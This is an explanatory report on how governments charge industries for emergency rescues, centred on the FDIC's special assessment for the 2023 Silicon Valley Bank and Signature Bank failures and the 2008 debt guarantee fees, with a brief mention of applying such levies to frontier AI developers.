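# Industry levies to recover the cost of emergency interventions, from bank rescues to frontier AI

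## Who pays when a government steps in to stop a crisis

An industry levy is a compulsory charge that a government places on firms in one industry. One of its uses is to recover what the government spent on stopping a crisis in that industry, so that the firms pay rather than taxpayers at large. The clearest American examples come from banking.

On 12 March 2023, the US government promised to protect every depositor of two failed banks, Silicon Valley Bank in California and Signature Bank in New York. Together, the banks had held an estimated $231.1 billion in deposits above the limit of public insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The Treasury, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks, jointly announced that taxpayers would bear no loss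 and that a special assessment on banks would recover any cost of supporting the uninsured depositors (Treasury, Fed, and FDIC, 2023). Banks that had not failed would therefore cover the shortfall if selling the two banks' assets did not raise enough to repay those depositors. Shareholders and some of the two banks' lenders received no protection.

The question of who pays now also arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A serious accident or misuse could force public agencies to spend heavily at short notice, and the developer might be unable to repay the cost. Before the weekend of the rescue, bank regulators already had a fund and a legal duty to recover what they spent from it, but the AI industry has no comparable fund.

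### Deposit insurance and the Deposit Insurance Fund

Deposit insurance is a promise that depositors will get their money back, up to a limit, if their bank fails. The limit in the United States is $250,000 per depositor, per insured bank, for each category of account ownership, according to the FDIC's *What We Do*. A person with $250,000 in her own account and a share of a joint account at the same bank is insured for both, because the accounts are in different ownership categories. A company that keeps $10 million at one bank to pay its staff is insured for only $250,000 of it. No depositor has lost insured money in a bank failure since the insurance began on 1 January 1934.

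The FDIC pays for its interventions from the Deposit Insurance Fund and receives no appropriations from Congress. Insured banks pay quarterly insurance premiums, called assessments, into the Fund, which also earns interest on its Treasury securities. According to Shah's *FDIC-Insured Banks' Q3 Earnings Grow Y/Y, Asset Quality Holds Steady*, the Fund held $163.5 billion on 30 September 2026, after taking in $3 billion from banks and $1.3 billion in interest that quarter. That is about $1.50 for every $100 of insured deposits. The Treasury backs the Fund if it runs short.

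The Fund grew that quarter even though four banks failed. It exists to cover ordinary failures, so banks receive no separate bill for them. Each bank's insurance premium depends on its own riskiness and on the state of the Fund as a whole. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting premiums, citing the Fund's financial health (Sanneh 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*).

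### Why large depositors normally take losses

When a bank fails, the FDIC takes control of it as receiver instead of leaving it to ordinary bankruptcy. The FDIC then sells the bank's assets and pays its creditors. For example, a failed bank might have $50 billion of insured deposits and $100 billion of uninsured deposits, and its assets might sell for $135 billion, or 90 cents for each dollar it owes depositors. The FDIC pays the insured depositors in full and takes over their claim on the bank. It recovers $45 billion on that claim, so the Deposit Insurance Fund loses $5 billion. The uninsured depositors receive $90 billion and lose $10 billion, none of which other banks or taxpayers cover.

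This outcome follows from two rules in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. The FDIC must meet its obligation to insured depositors in the way that costs the Fund least, and it may not add to the Fund's losses by protecting the uninsured portion of deposits or other creditors. Large depositors can still recover all their money if a healthy bank buys the failed one and chooses to take on their deposits. The law allows this as long as the Fund loses no more on those deposits than it would have in a liquidation.

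Congress limited deposit insurance partly because it expected people with more than $250,000 at stake to look after themselves, by watching how their bank behaves and moving their money if it took foolish risks. Their scrutiny may also discipline the bank. Protecting these depositors weakens their incentive to keep watch, because people take less care to avoid losses they do not bear. Economists call this moral hazard.

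But depositors who expect to lose ten cents on the dollar have good reason to withdraw their money before the bank closes, and so do depositors at similar banks. In March 2023 officials feared that a run by uninsured depositors would spread to banks that were still sound.

### The systemic risk exception

In such cases, the systemic risk exception allows the FDIC to depart from both rules. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each recommend using it in writing, by a vote of at least two-thirds of their members. The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President, must then find that following the usual rules for a failed bank would seriously harm economic conditions or financial stability, and that the proposed action would avoid or reduce the harm. The FDIC may then protect whomever it needs to while it winds up the bank.

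In the hypothetical case, the FDIC would now pay all $150 billion of deposits and still recover only $135 billion, so the Fund would lose $15 billion instead of $5 billion. The additional $10 billion is the cost of the rescue, and the FDIC is required to charge banks a special assessment only for that part. The Fund absorbs the first $5 billion, as it would in any other failure.

It is still debatable whether the 2023 rescue was necessary. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the FDIC's actions likely helped prevent further instability. Part of its evidence is that withdrawals from commercial banks outside the 25 largest slowed in the week after the failures and stabilised the following week. That timing fits its conclusion, but the Federal Reserve announced extra funding for banks on the same Sunday, so the slowdown cannot be credited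 to either measure alone. The Congressional Research Service leaves more room for doubt, noting that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals on their own and that officials with broad emergency powers may use them too early. The case for charging the surviving banks is much weaker if they would have survived without the rescue.

### The duty to recover the loss

Under Section 13(c)(4)(G) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which contains the exception, the FDIC "shall recover" the resulting loss to the Fund through one or more special assessments on insured banks, the holding companies that own them, or both. The FDIC needs the Treasury Secretary's agreement to charge holding companies. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) puts the loss in the 2023 case at $16.7 billion as of 30 September 2025.

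The word "shall" requires the FDIC to collect. It cannot forgive the debt because times are hard or leave the Fund to refill slowly from ordinary premiums. It can choose how to divide the bill, but the rates must be high enough to cover the loss, and in setting them it must consider which kinds of firms benefited from the rescue, the state of the economy and the effects on the industry. Any excess it collects goes into the Fund. Congress amended the exception in 2026, but the change concerned reports by the failed bank's supervisor and the scope of the GAO's review, and left the duty to recover the loss in place.

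One result is that officials decide on the rescue and the billing at the same time. The Treasury Secretary can truthfully say that day that taxpayers will not pay, because the law already assigns the cost to banks, which have no vote in the decision.

Their complaint has some merit. As the Congressional Research Service points out, if all deposits had been insured from the start, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank would have paid premiums for that coverage like other banks, and the Fund would have been larger when they failed. Instead, the two banks paid no premium for the extra protection their depositors received, and they could not be charged after they failed. But the statute directs the FDIC to consider which banks gained from the rescue, and a bank with many nervous uninsured depositors may have gained a good deal even if it never asked for help.

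### Five ways to charge $10 billion

A special assessment is one of five charges that could pay for the hypothetical $10 billion rescue, and people often confuse them in public debate.

With a regular premium, nobody receives a new bill. The Fund covers the $10 billion with money that banks have paid in over the years. At the 2026 rate of $3 billion a quarter, premiums would replace that amount in about ten months. Every insured bank contributes, including small ones with no uninsured deposits, and the failed bank contributed until it closed. The premium covers failures in general, and its rate does not depend on any single failure.

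A special assessment starts from the estimated loss and works backwards to a rate. Suppose the loss is $10 billion and the FDIC charges banks according to their uninsured deposits, which total $5 trillion across the industry. The rate is then 0.2%, or 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and a bank with $20 billion of uninsured deposits owes $40 million, perhaps in eight quarterly instalments of $5 million. If the final loss turns out to be $9 billion, banks receive a refund or credit for the difference, and if it is higher than estimated, they pay an extra charge. This adjustment is called a true-up. The special assessment of 2023 appeared on the same quarterly invoice as the regular premium, which helps explain why people confuse the two. The FDIC calculated the premium from each bank's latest figures but based the special assessment on uninsured deposits at 31 December 2022,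 so a bank could not lower the special charge by shedding deposits after the rescue.

A guarantee fee is the price firms pay for government protection while it lasts. For example, a government might guarantee $500 billion of bank debt or deposits for two years and charge 1% a year, which would raise $10 billion. Only firms that take the guarantee pay, and they pay whether or not anything goes wrong. If none of them defaults, the government keeps the $10 billion. If defaults cost $25 billion, it has to find the other $15 billion elsewhere. When the US government sold guarantees of this kind in 2008, it planned to cover any shortfall with a special assessment on the whole insured industry, as the FDIC's *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* explains.

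A tax does not have to fall on those connected to the rescue. Congress could let the Treasury cover the $10 billion loss from general revenue, at about $67 for each of 150 million taxpayers. It could also tax only banks and earmark the proceeds. To a bank, this industry levy would look much like a special assessment, but the amount would not have to be tied to the loss. Congress could set any rate, keep the tax in force after recovering the $10 billion, and later spend the proceeds on something else. The FDIC must aim its special assessment at recovering the loss and cannot turn it into a standing source of revenue.

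Damages differ from levies because a court orders a particular person or firm to pay for harm it wrongfully caused, and the claimant has to prove both the wrong and the causal link. In the invented case, the FDIC, as receiver, might sue the failed bank's directors for recklessness and win a judgment for the full $10 billion. If the directors' insurance and personal wealth come to $300 million, the other $9.7 billion stays unpaid. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof, and such a defendant has less reason to fear liability. A bank can owe a premium, a special assessment or a guarantee fee without having done anything wrong, and paying it is not an admission of fault. Because no one has to establish fault, an agency can send out invoices while the lawsuit over the failure is still in its early stages.

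### Four choices in every levy

Anyone who designs a levy has to decide who pays, on what base, when, and under what authority. The base is the quantity to which the rate applies, and it can matter as much as the list of payers. In the example above, a bank with $20 billion of deposits, all uninsured, owed $40 million, while a bank with the same amount of deposits, all insured, owed nothing. If the FDIC had instead charged all deposits, and these totaled $20 trillion, a rate of 5 basis points would have raised the same amount overall. Each of the two banks would have owed $10 million, and the other $30 million of the first bank's bill would have shifted to other banks.

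Whether the firm that causes an emergency shares in the cost depends on when the levy is collected. The firm pays premiums beforehand and guarantee fees while it is at risk. By the time the government charges a special assessment, the firm is usually gone, but the government knows roughly how much it needs, which nobody knew when the premium was set.

Authority is the legal power to make firms pay, and it can determine the other three. The FDIC could promise on a Sunday evening that banks would cover the loss because Congress had long before given it the power to charge insured banks and their holding companies, and only them. It could not have billed the technology companies and investors whose large deposits it had just saved, even though they benefited most directly. Charging them would have required Congress to pass a new law after the money had gone out.

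## The assessment charged afterwards: recovering the losses of the 2023 bank failures

Congress gave the FDIC the power to charge banks for the rescue of March 2023 but left the agency to design the charge. The FDIC proposed a method that May, received 312 comment letters, and adopted it in November with few changes. Banks made their first payment on 28 June 2024, more than 15 months after the rescue, and the Deposit Insurance Fund carried the loss in the meantime. Anyone with a bank's deposit figures can work out its share by hand. The total is harder to determine because it depends on what the FDIC gets for the failed banks' assets and on a lawsuit by the successor to one bank's parent company.

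### Separating the cost of the rescue from the cost of the failures

To charge banks only for the extra cost of the rescue, the FDIC had to separate the loss from protecting uninsured depositors from the loss it would have suffered anyway. It did this using the uninsured share of each failed bank's deposits. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2023), the FDIC put the total loss on Silicon Valley Bank at $17.8 billion. Uninsured deposits made up 88% of that bank's deposits when it failed, so the FDIC attributed 88% of the loss, or $15.7 billion, to the rescue. The loss on Signature Bank was $0.9 billion and the uninsured share was 67%, so the FDIC attributed another $0.6 billion to the rescue.

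Together the two amounts came to $16.3 billion of the $18.7 billion total loss. The Fund bore the other $2.4 billion, although one commenter wanted banks to repay the whole loss.

The same method gives the right answer for the hypothetical bank used earlier. Two-thirds of its deposits were uninsured, and two-thirds of its $15 billion shortfall is $10 billion, which was the extra cost of the rescue. The method works because in an ordinary failure insured and uninsured claims share the shortfall in proportion to their size.

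The method assumes, though, that the failed bank's assets would have sold for the same price without a rescue. In a wider panic they might have sold for less. The Fund would then have lost more on the insured deposits alone, and the true extra cost of the rescue would have been smaller than the amount the FDIC charged for. Nobody can know what the assets would have sold for without a rescue, so a fixed proportion is a defensible substitute.

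The amount that banks had to repay also depended on how the losses were split between Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, because the two had different shares of uninsured deposits. Between May and November 2023 the FDIC raised its loss estimate for Silicon Valley Bank from $16.1 billion to $17.8 billion, mainly because it expected to recover less from the bank's assets and to pay more on its liabilities. It cut the estimate for Signature Bank from $2.4 billion to $0.9 billion, mostly because that bank's assets brought in more than expected. The combined estimate rose by only $0.2 billion, but the part that banks had to repay rose by $0.5 billion, from $15.8 billion to $16.3 billion, because more of the loss now came from Silicon Valley Bank, which had the larger uninsured share.

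### The formula and the banks that pay

A bank's assessment base is the uninsured deposits it reported for 31 December 2022, less $5 billion. In November 2023 all the banks' bases totalled $6.0 trillion, and the $16.3 billion to be recovered was about 27 basis points of that. The FDIC spread the charge over eight quarters, from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025, at 3.36 basis points a quarter. Each payment falls due about three months after the quarter ends, so the eighth was due on 30 March 2026. The FDIC later reduced the rate for that last payment to 2.97 basis points.

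A bank that had $105 billion of uninsured deposits on the base date has an assessment base of $100 billion. It pays $33.6 million in each of the first seven quarters, at 3.36 basis points, and $29.7 million in the eighth, at 2.97 basis points, for a total of $264.9 million. The table compares this bank with smaller ones.

| Uninsured deposits on 31 December 2022 | Assessment base | Each of the first seven payments | Eighth payment | Total | Total as a share of uninsured deposits |
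|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| $6 billion | $1 billion | $336,000 | $297,000 | $2.6 million | 4.4 basis points |
| $25 billion | $20 billion | $6.7 million | $5.9 million | $53.0 million | 21.2 basis points |
| $105 billion | $100 billion | $33.6 million | $29.7 million | $264.9 million | 25.2 basis points |

All banks pay the same rate on their base, but the deduction offsets a smaller share of a larger bank's uninsured deposits, so larger banks pay more per dollar of those deposits.

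The deduction also exempts smaller banks without a sudden jump in the bill. If the FDIC had instead exempted every bank with up to $5 billion of uninsured deposits and charged all others on the full amount at the same rates, a bank with $5.01 billion would have owed about $13 million and a bank with $4.99 billion nothing. With the deduction, the bank with $5.01 billion owes about $26,000. The FDIC considered a cut-off based on total assets but rejected it because it would have created this kind of jump.

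A company that owns several banks gets one deduction, which its banks share in proportion to their uninsured deposits. The FDIC gave the example of a group whose three banks hold $50 billion, $40 billion and $10 billion. They deduct $2.5 billion, $2 billion and $0.5 billion, and together they pay on $95 billion, just as a single bank with $100 billion would. If each bank had its own full deduction, the group would have paid less than the single bank.

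When it adopted the rule, the FDIC expected 114 banking organisations to pay, counting each group as one. They made up 2.6% of all banking organisations and held 81.3% of the industry's assets. The burden within this group is also uneven:

| Total assets of the organisation | Number paying | Share of the special assessment | Share of industry assets | Average bill, at $16.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
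| Over $50 billion | 48 | 95.3% | 74.5% | about $324 million |
| $5 billion to $50 billion | 66 | 4.7% | 6.8% | about $12 million |
| Under $5 billion | 0 | 0% | 0% | $0 |

The FDIC concluded that large and regional banks with many uninsured deposits had gained most from the rescue, though some commenters disputed this. It noted that uninsured deposits averaged 50.4% of domestic deposits at organisations with more than $250 billion in assets, and 33.0% at those with between $1 billion and $5 billion.

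### Why the charge looks back to December 2022

The December figures were out of date by the time the FDIC published its proposal. Uninsured deposits had fallen by about 8% across all banks in the first quarter of 2023. They had fallen by 2.1% on average at the eight largest and most interconnected US banks, and especially sharply at banks with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Thirteen commenters, including two trade associations and several members of Congress, asked for more recent figures, arguing that a bank should not pay for uninsured deposits it no longer held. Most suggested 31 March or 30 June 2023, and others wanted the FDIC to use new figures each quarter.

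The FDIC kept the December date because it thought those figures best approximated how exposed each bank would have been to a run without the rescue. A bank that lost a tenth of its uninsured deposits in March 2023 had probably been in more danger than one that lost none. A later date would have reduced that bank's bill and shifted the difference to banks that had lost little. The commenters' objection still had some merit, because the rescue evidently did not keep those deposits in place, and a bank that lost them benefited less than its December figures suggest.

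The stronger argument for a past date is that no bank can shrink its bill afterwards. Suppose the FDIC had used current figures each quarter, and before the first quarter the bank with $105 billion had persuaded customers to spread $20 billion of their money across several banks, so that insurance covered all of it. The bank would have saved about $53 million. The FDIC would still have needed the full $16.3 billion, so it would have had to raise the rate for everyone else, which would have given other banks more reason to do the same. Under the rule as adopted, a bank could still correct the figure it had reported for December 2022, subject to review by the FDIC, and some did.

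The FDIC also rejected a compromise that would have based half the assessment on December 2022 figures and half on December 2023 figures. Three commenters worried that charging for uninsured deposits would discourage banks from holding them. Banks cannot reduce their 2023 assessment this way, because the deposits have already been counted. But they might hold slightly fewer uninsured deposits ahead of the next assessment if they expect the FDIC to use the same kind of base.

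Banks cannot avoid the remaining payments by merging or by leaving deposit insurance. A bank that buys another takes over its bill, but the merged bank keeps both deductions. If the bank with $105 billion bought the one with $6 billion, it would pay on $101 billion, not $106 billion. A bank that voluntarily gives up its deposit insurance owes the whole remaining amount at once.

The FDIC left out the deposits of three banks that had already failed, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank. The banks that acquired these deposits, including JPMorgan Chase, which took over First Republic on 1 May 2023, therefore pay no special assessment on them. The FDIC did not want the charge to deter healthy banks from buying failing ones.

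### Paying over two years

The FDIC considered collecting the whole sum in one quarter but worried about taking too much, because the 2023 rule gave banks no way to get an excess back. Spreading the assessment over eight payments let the FDIC improve its estimate before it collected the last of the money. It also left banks with more cash to lend and to meet withdrawals.

The assessment was due in eight instalments, but the FDIC assumed that banks would record the full cost in a single quarter, because US accounting rules require a firm to record a loss once it is probable and the firm can reasonably estimate it. The FDIC estimated that the charge would take 20.4% of that quarter's pre-tax income on average, with 15 organisations losing more than 30% and 25 losing less than 5%. Seven commenters asked for permission to phase in the effect on the capital that regulators require banks to hold.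 The FDIC declined because it expected the charge to reduce the payers' core capital by only 0.62% on average and to leave none of them below the minimum.

The Treasury may still bear some of the cost through lost tax revenue. A 2017 tax law prevents banks with $50 billion or more in assets from deducting their regular insurance premiums, and limits the deduction for banks with between $10 billion and $50 billion. According to the Federal Register notice, these limits do not apply to special assessments of this kind. If banks deducted all $16.7 billion that the FDIC planned to collect, they would pay about $3.5 billion less in tax at the federal corporate rate of 21%. The promise that taxpayers would bear no loss was accurate about the Fund but did not account for this effect.

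### A loss that kept moving

The FDIC will know the exact loss only when it closes the two receiverships, which may be years after the last regular payment. Until then it revises the estimate as assets sell and claims are settled. The table combines the figures in the 2023 rule with the FDIC's later estimates for March 2024 and September 2025.

| Date of estimate | Total loss on the two banks | Amount to recover from banks | Plan for collecting it |
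|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 (proposal) | $18.5 billion | $15.8 billion | 12.5 basis points a year for two years |
| November 2023 (final rule) | $18.7 billion | $16.3 billion | 3.36 basis points a quarter for eight quarters |
| 31 March 2024 | $22.5 billion | $19.2 billion | Two further quarters expected, at a lower rate |
| 30 September 2025 | Not given | $16.7 billion | Eighth payment reduced to 2.97 basis points |

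The loss estimate rose by nearly $3 billion before the first payment was due. It later exceeded $20 billion, according to Klienpaste (2026), who wrote to the FDIC for the American Bankers Association, and then fell by roughly $2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. These swings are large compared with the quarterly payments. A bank with an assessment base of $100 billion would have expected to pay about $270 million in total under the November 2023 rule and over $300 million after the March 2024 estimate.

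The FDIC had expected to collect about $2.0 billion a quarter, but the first six payments averaged about $2.1 billion, for a total of $12.7 billion. They were larger because corrected deposit reports had raised the total assessment base from $6.0 trillion to roughly $6.3 trillion.

The 2023 rule let the FDIC respond to a changing loss in several ways. It could stop early if it collected enough before the eighth quarter, or continue afterwards at no more than 3.36 basis points a quarter if it had collected too little. If the final loss still exceeded the amount collected when it closed the receiverships, it could collect the rest in one last charge. But it could not reduce the rate for a single quarter or return any excess. One commenter had asked in 2023 for credits against future premiums if the FDIC collected too much, but the FDIC did not adopt the idea.

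### The amendment of December 2025

By late 2025 the FDIC expected to have $14.8 billion after the seventh payment, and it needed $16.7 billion. Without a change to the rule, an eighth payment at the usual rate would have brought the total to $16.9 billion. On 19 December 2025 the FDIC published an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The rule reduced the eighth payment to 2.97 basis points, enough to collect the missing $1.9 billion, and saved banks $246 million. The FDIC said a normal comment period would probably have delayed the payment, so it accepted comments after publishing the rule, until 20 January 2026.

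The amendment also lets banks receive a credit against their regular insurance premiums for any excess the FDIC collects. According to a statement published by the FDIC, the earlier rule made banks pay for a shortfall but gave them nothing back for an excess. If a bank's credit is larger than its next premium, the remainder carries over to later quarters until the bank has used it up.

The FDIC will compare what it has collected with its estimate of the loss twice, first when the litigation with SVB Financial Trust ends in a settlement or a judgment that can no longer be appealed, and again when it closes the receiverships. If it has collected too much at either point, each bank receives a credit in proportion to what it paid. If it has collected too little when the receiverships close, the banks owe one final charge, with at least 45 days' notice. The amendment removed the option of collecting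 for extra quarters before then, because the FDIC expected collections through the eighth payment to cover the estimated loss.

For most banks this true-up is a small share of the bill. Suppose the FDIC has collected $16.7 billion and the final loss is $17.2 billion. The bank with a base of $100 billion would owe about $7.9 million more, on top of the $264.9 million already paid. If the final loss is $16.2 billion, it would receive a credit of about the same amount. The credit includes no interest, unlike a refund for an overpayment caused by a misreported deposit figure. A bank receives no credit if it has left deposit insurance and no other insured bank has taken over its deposits.

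The lawsuit was the largest known uncertainty. SVB Financial Trust took over the claims of Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company, which had kept about $1.71 billion on deposit at the bank. The FDIC had promised to protect all the bank's depositors, but it withheld this money, arguing in court that it had defences against the claim. In the meantime, it counted the full $1.71 billion as a loss in its $16.7 billion estimate, so it charged banks as though it would lose the case.

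### What the banks asked for

Banking associations broadly welcomed the amendment. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, supported the changes and appreciated the greater openness about the recovery of losses. The American Bankers Association wanted the FDIC to go further. In her letter, Klienpaste asked it to skip the eighth payment and settle the difference once the lawsuit and the receiverships had ended, or failing that, to charge half the original rate, about 1.68 basis points.

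She argued in part that the estimated loss was falling and would probably keep falling. But a decline over one or two quarters is weak evidence about the next, since the estimate had climbed from $15.8 billion to more than $20 billion before it started to fall.

The argument about the lawsuit was much better. Without the eighth payment, which would raise about $1.9 billion, the FDIC would have held $14.8 billion. If it won the disputed claim of $1.71 billion and nothing else changed, the loss would fall to about $15.0 billion, and banks would have owed only another $0.2 billion. If it lost, they would have owed the full $1.9 billion, which the 2023 rule already allowed the FDIC to collect later. The Fund did not need the money urgently in either case.

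But postponing the payment would have shifted a risk onto the Fund and the other payers. The shortfall charge comes only when the receiverships close, perhaps years later. If one of the 110 organisations still paying in September 2025 failed before then, the others would have had to cover its share. (There had been 114 before mergers, and the buyers took over those bills.) The FDIC avoided this risk by collecting first, which left the banks to wait for any refund.

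Waiting for the credit costs banks interest that the credit will not repay, but the amount is small beside the assessment itself. In its analysis of the amendment, the FDIC used an interest rate of 3.88% to value the money that banks would keep. At that rate, $1.71 billion earns about $66 million a year, spread over all the banks that paid. For the bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits, the lost interest is roughly $1 million a year.

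The FDIC does not appear to have taken up either request or to have since issued a final rule. The interim rule can remain in force without one.

### The claim of SVB Financial Trust

The case over the parent company's deposit went to trial in San Jose, California, at the end of June 2026. As Sanneh reported in *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits* (2026), the FDIC argued that Silicon Valley Bank's executives had "gambled" with depositors' money. The parent company replied that regulators were using hindsight to criticise decisions that were reasonable at the time.

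The FDIC's defence relied on setoff, which lets a debtor subtract what the creditor owes them. The failed bank owed its parent a deposit of $1.71 billion. If the parent owed the bank more than that in damages, the FDIC, acting for the bank, could keep the deposit. The FDIC therefore had to prove that the parent was responsible for the bank's losses.

Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled for the FDIC on 28 August 2026, after a 12-day non-jury trial. She found that Silicon Valley Bank's chief financial officer, its treasurer and others had acted negligently, according to *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* (Stempel, 2026). With the directors' encouragement, they had invested heavily in long-term government bonds and mortgage-backed securities, which lost at least $4.52 billion in value when interest rates rose. *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*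 (Williams, 2026) summarises the finding as negligence that put yield ahead of safety.

The trust's two main objections were that the law protected the directors' honest business judgements, and that the losses became real only because the FDIC sold the securities at a loss. The judge rejected both and held the parent responsible because it had chosen to run the bank through its own officers and under its own company-wide policies and limits. Archer's *Judge Says Risky Investments Wipe SVB's $1.7B FDIC Claim* (2026) reports that the parent's investment strategy cost the bank more than $5 billion, about three times the value of the deposit.

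The trust lost again on 9 September, this time in a federal appeals court. As Russ reported in *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff* (2026), the court held that the FDIC kept its right to setoff as a defence even though it had not filed a claim in the parent's bankruptcy. The FDIC can therefore use the damages to cancel the deposit claim, but this defence does not by itself let it collect the rest of the $5 billion.

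If the August ruling stands and nothing else in the estimate changes, the loss to recover falls from $16.7 billion to about $15.0 billion. Banks would have paid about 10% too much. The bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would receive a credit of about $27 million, and the bank with $6 billion about $270,000. The trust's beneficiaries, who are creditors of the failed bank's parent, would bear the $1.71 billion instead of the surviving banks. These creditors are closer to the cause of the failure than the banks that paid the assessment, because their money was in the company the judge held responsible.

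Before granting any credits, the FDIC must wait until the ruling can no longer be appealed, then compare its total collections with its estimate of the whole loss at that date. If it has lost money on other assets in the meantime, the credits will be smaller or disappear. The FDIC is also suing 17 former executives and directors of Silicon Valley Bank, including its former chief executive Gregory Becker, for billions of dollars. Any money it recovers could reduce the loss and so the banks' bill, but the defendants are unlikely to be able to pay most of that sum, so most of the cost will probably stay with the banks.

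## The fee charged for protection: the 2008 debt guarantee

In 2023 the FDIC charged surviving banks a special assessment for a loss that had already happened. In October 2008 it had used the same legal power, the systemic risk exception, to sell protection in advance. It guaranteed debt that banks and their affiliates sold to investors, and charged them a fee for the guarantee. The fees came to nearly 70 times what the FDIC paid out on defaults, so many bankers and officials describe the programme as a rescue funded by the industry. Several economists call it a large subsidy, because private investors were charging far more for the same risk.

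### Why banks needed a guarantor

Large banks borrow from investors as well as from depositors, and they must replace old debt as it falls due. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, investors almost stopped lending to banks. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Guarantees and Contingent Payments in TARP and Related Programs* (2009), banks sold only $661 million of senior debt that month, 94% less than a year earlier. Banks had also stopped trusting each other. The gap between the interest rate they charged one another and the rate on US Treasury bills, normally just under 25 basis points, reached 415 on 9 October.

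Several European governments had by then promised to guarantee their banks' debt, and US officials feared that investors would move their money to Europe. Officials did not expect Congress to approve more money for an American guarantee, since it had only just reluctantly agreed to the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) for rescuing financial firms. They also believed that the Federal Reserve could not guarantee bank debt directly. The remaining option was for the FDIC to provide the guarantee under the systemic risk exception.

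Until then, most observers had thought the exception applied to one failing bank at a time. The agencies read it as covering a threat to the whole banking industry. The Government Accountability Office later found some support for this reading but considered it open to question. Congress ended this use of the exception in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. The FDIC can now set up a similar debt guarantee only for solvent firms, up to a limit the Treasury Secretary sets, and only after Congress approves it by joint resolution.

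### What the guarantee covered

The FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve announced the programme on 14 October 2008. One part, the Debt Guarantee Program, covered newly issued senior unsecured debt, which has no collateral behind it but which a firm must repay before its lower-ranking debts. The other part covered certain deposit accounts.

American Banker reported in 2012 that the Treasury originally wanted the FDIC to guarantee all existing bank debt too. That would have given a windfall to investors who had bought the debt at their own risk, and the total might have been more than the FDIC could cover. Another early proposal would have made investors lose 10% of what they were owed on any bond that defaulted. Many officials thought this would defeat the purpose, and the final programme protected investors in full.

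The FDIC capped each firm's guaranteed debt at 125% of its senior unsecured debt that was outstanding on 30 September 2008 and due by 30 June 2009. A firm with $40 billion of such debt could replace all of it and borrow $10 billion more under the guarantee. A bank with none could issue guaranteed debt of up to 2% of its total liabilities, or $200 million if it owed $10 billion.

The guarantee was worth little until the FDIC settled how quickly it would pay. Under its first rule, investors in a bank's debt would be paid only after the bank failed, and investors in a holding company's debt only after the company filed for bankruptcy and their claim was allowed. The rating agency Standard & Poor's warned that it could not rate such debt AAA, as it did the US government's own, because payment might come late. In November the FDIC changed the rule so that a single missed payment triggered the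 guarantee, and promised to keep paying interest and principal on the original schedule. It would then take over the investors' claim on the defaulting firm. Within days, several large banks sold $17 billion of guaranteed debt, after months without access to the market.

### Keeping strong firms in and weak firms out

A voluntary guarantee at a uniform price attracts the firms most likely to need it, which economists call adverse selection. If the strong firms leave, the fees come only from weak firms and may not cover their defaults.

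The FDIC's first defence was to enrol all of the roughly 14,000 eligible firms automatically. They paid nothing for the first 30 days and had until 5 December 2008 to opt out. Every firm within a holding company had to make the same choice, so a group could not enrol only its weak subsidiaries. A strong group could still leave as a whole, so officials told the nine largest banks that they had to take part.

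A participating firm could also have tried to guarantee only its riskiest debt and sell the rest without paying. To discourage this, the FDIC charged any firm that wanted to sell unguaranteed debt maturing after June 2012 a fee of 37.5 basis points on its whole cap. For a firm with a cap of $50 billion, the fee was $187.5 million.

The FDIC also refused many applicants. Bank regulators rate firms from 1 (strongest) to 5, and the FDIC barred those rated 4 or 5 from the start. It soon barred many firms rated 3 as well, along with newly founded banks, which fail more often than established ones. According to the FDIC's history of the programme, it restricted more than 1,600 banks and 1,400 holding companies and affiliates, over a third of those that had stayed in the programme.

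About 6,500 firms opted out, most of them small banks that rarely sold debt. Fewer than 50 large firms issued almost all the guaranteed debt. Citigroup issued the most, at $176 billion, followed by Bank of America and General Electric's finance arm, GE Capital, at $131 billion each.

### How the FDIC set the fee

Officials considered a minimal fee to encourage firms to join, a fee that would return borrowing costs to normal, and a fee that reflected the cost of possible defaults. The FDIC first proposed a flat 75 basis points a year. It based this rate on credit default swaps, contracts in which the buyer pays an annual premium and the seller covers the loss if a borrower defaults. The rate was well above the usual premium for insuring bank debt but far below the premium in October 2008.

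After banks commented on the proposal, the FDIC replaced the flat rate with a scale:

| Time until the debt falls due | Fee, in basis points a year |
|---|---|
| Up to 180 days | 50 |
| 181 to 364 days | 75 |
| 365 days or more | 100 |

Holding companies whose banks made up less than half of the group's assets paid 10 basis points more. From April 2009 the FDIC added a surcharge on new debt with a term of a year or more, which was lower for banks than for other issuers. The Congressional Oversight Panel put the surcharge at 10 basis points for banks and 20 for other issuers in one passage, and at 25 to 50 in another.

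Because the fee was annual, a long note cost much more to guarantee than a short one. A bank that sold a $1 billion three-year note at 100 basis points a year paid $10 million for each year, or $30 million in all. Guaranteeing a $1 billion note for 180 days cost about $2.5 million. With a 10-basis-point surcharge, the fee on the three-year note would have been $33 million.

Issuers paid the fee for the whole term when they sold the debt, so early fees were large. The FDIC's *Fees Assessed Under TLGP Debt Program* (2009) lists $6.87 billion assessed by the end of March 2009, less than six months after the programme began. Guaranteed debt never exceeded about $350 billion, and six months of fees on that amount at 100 basis points a year would have been only $1.75 billion.

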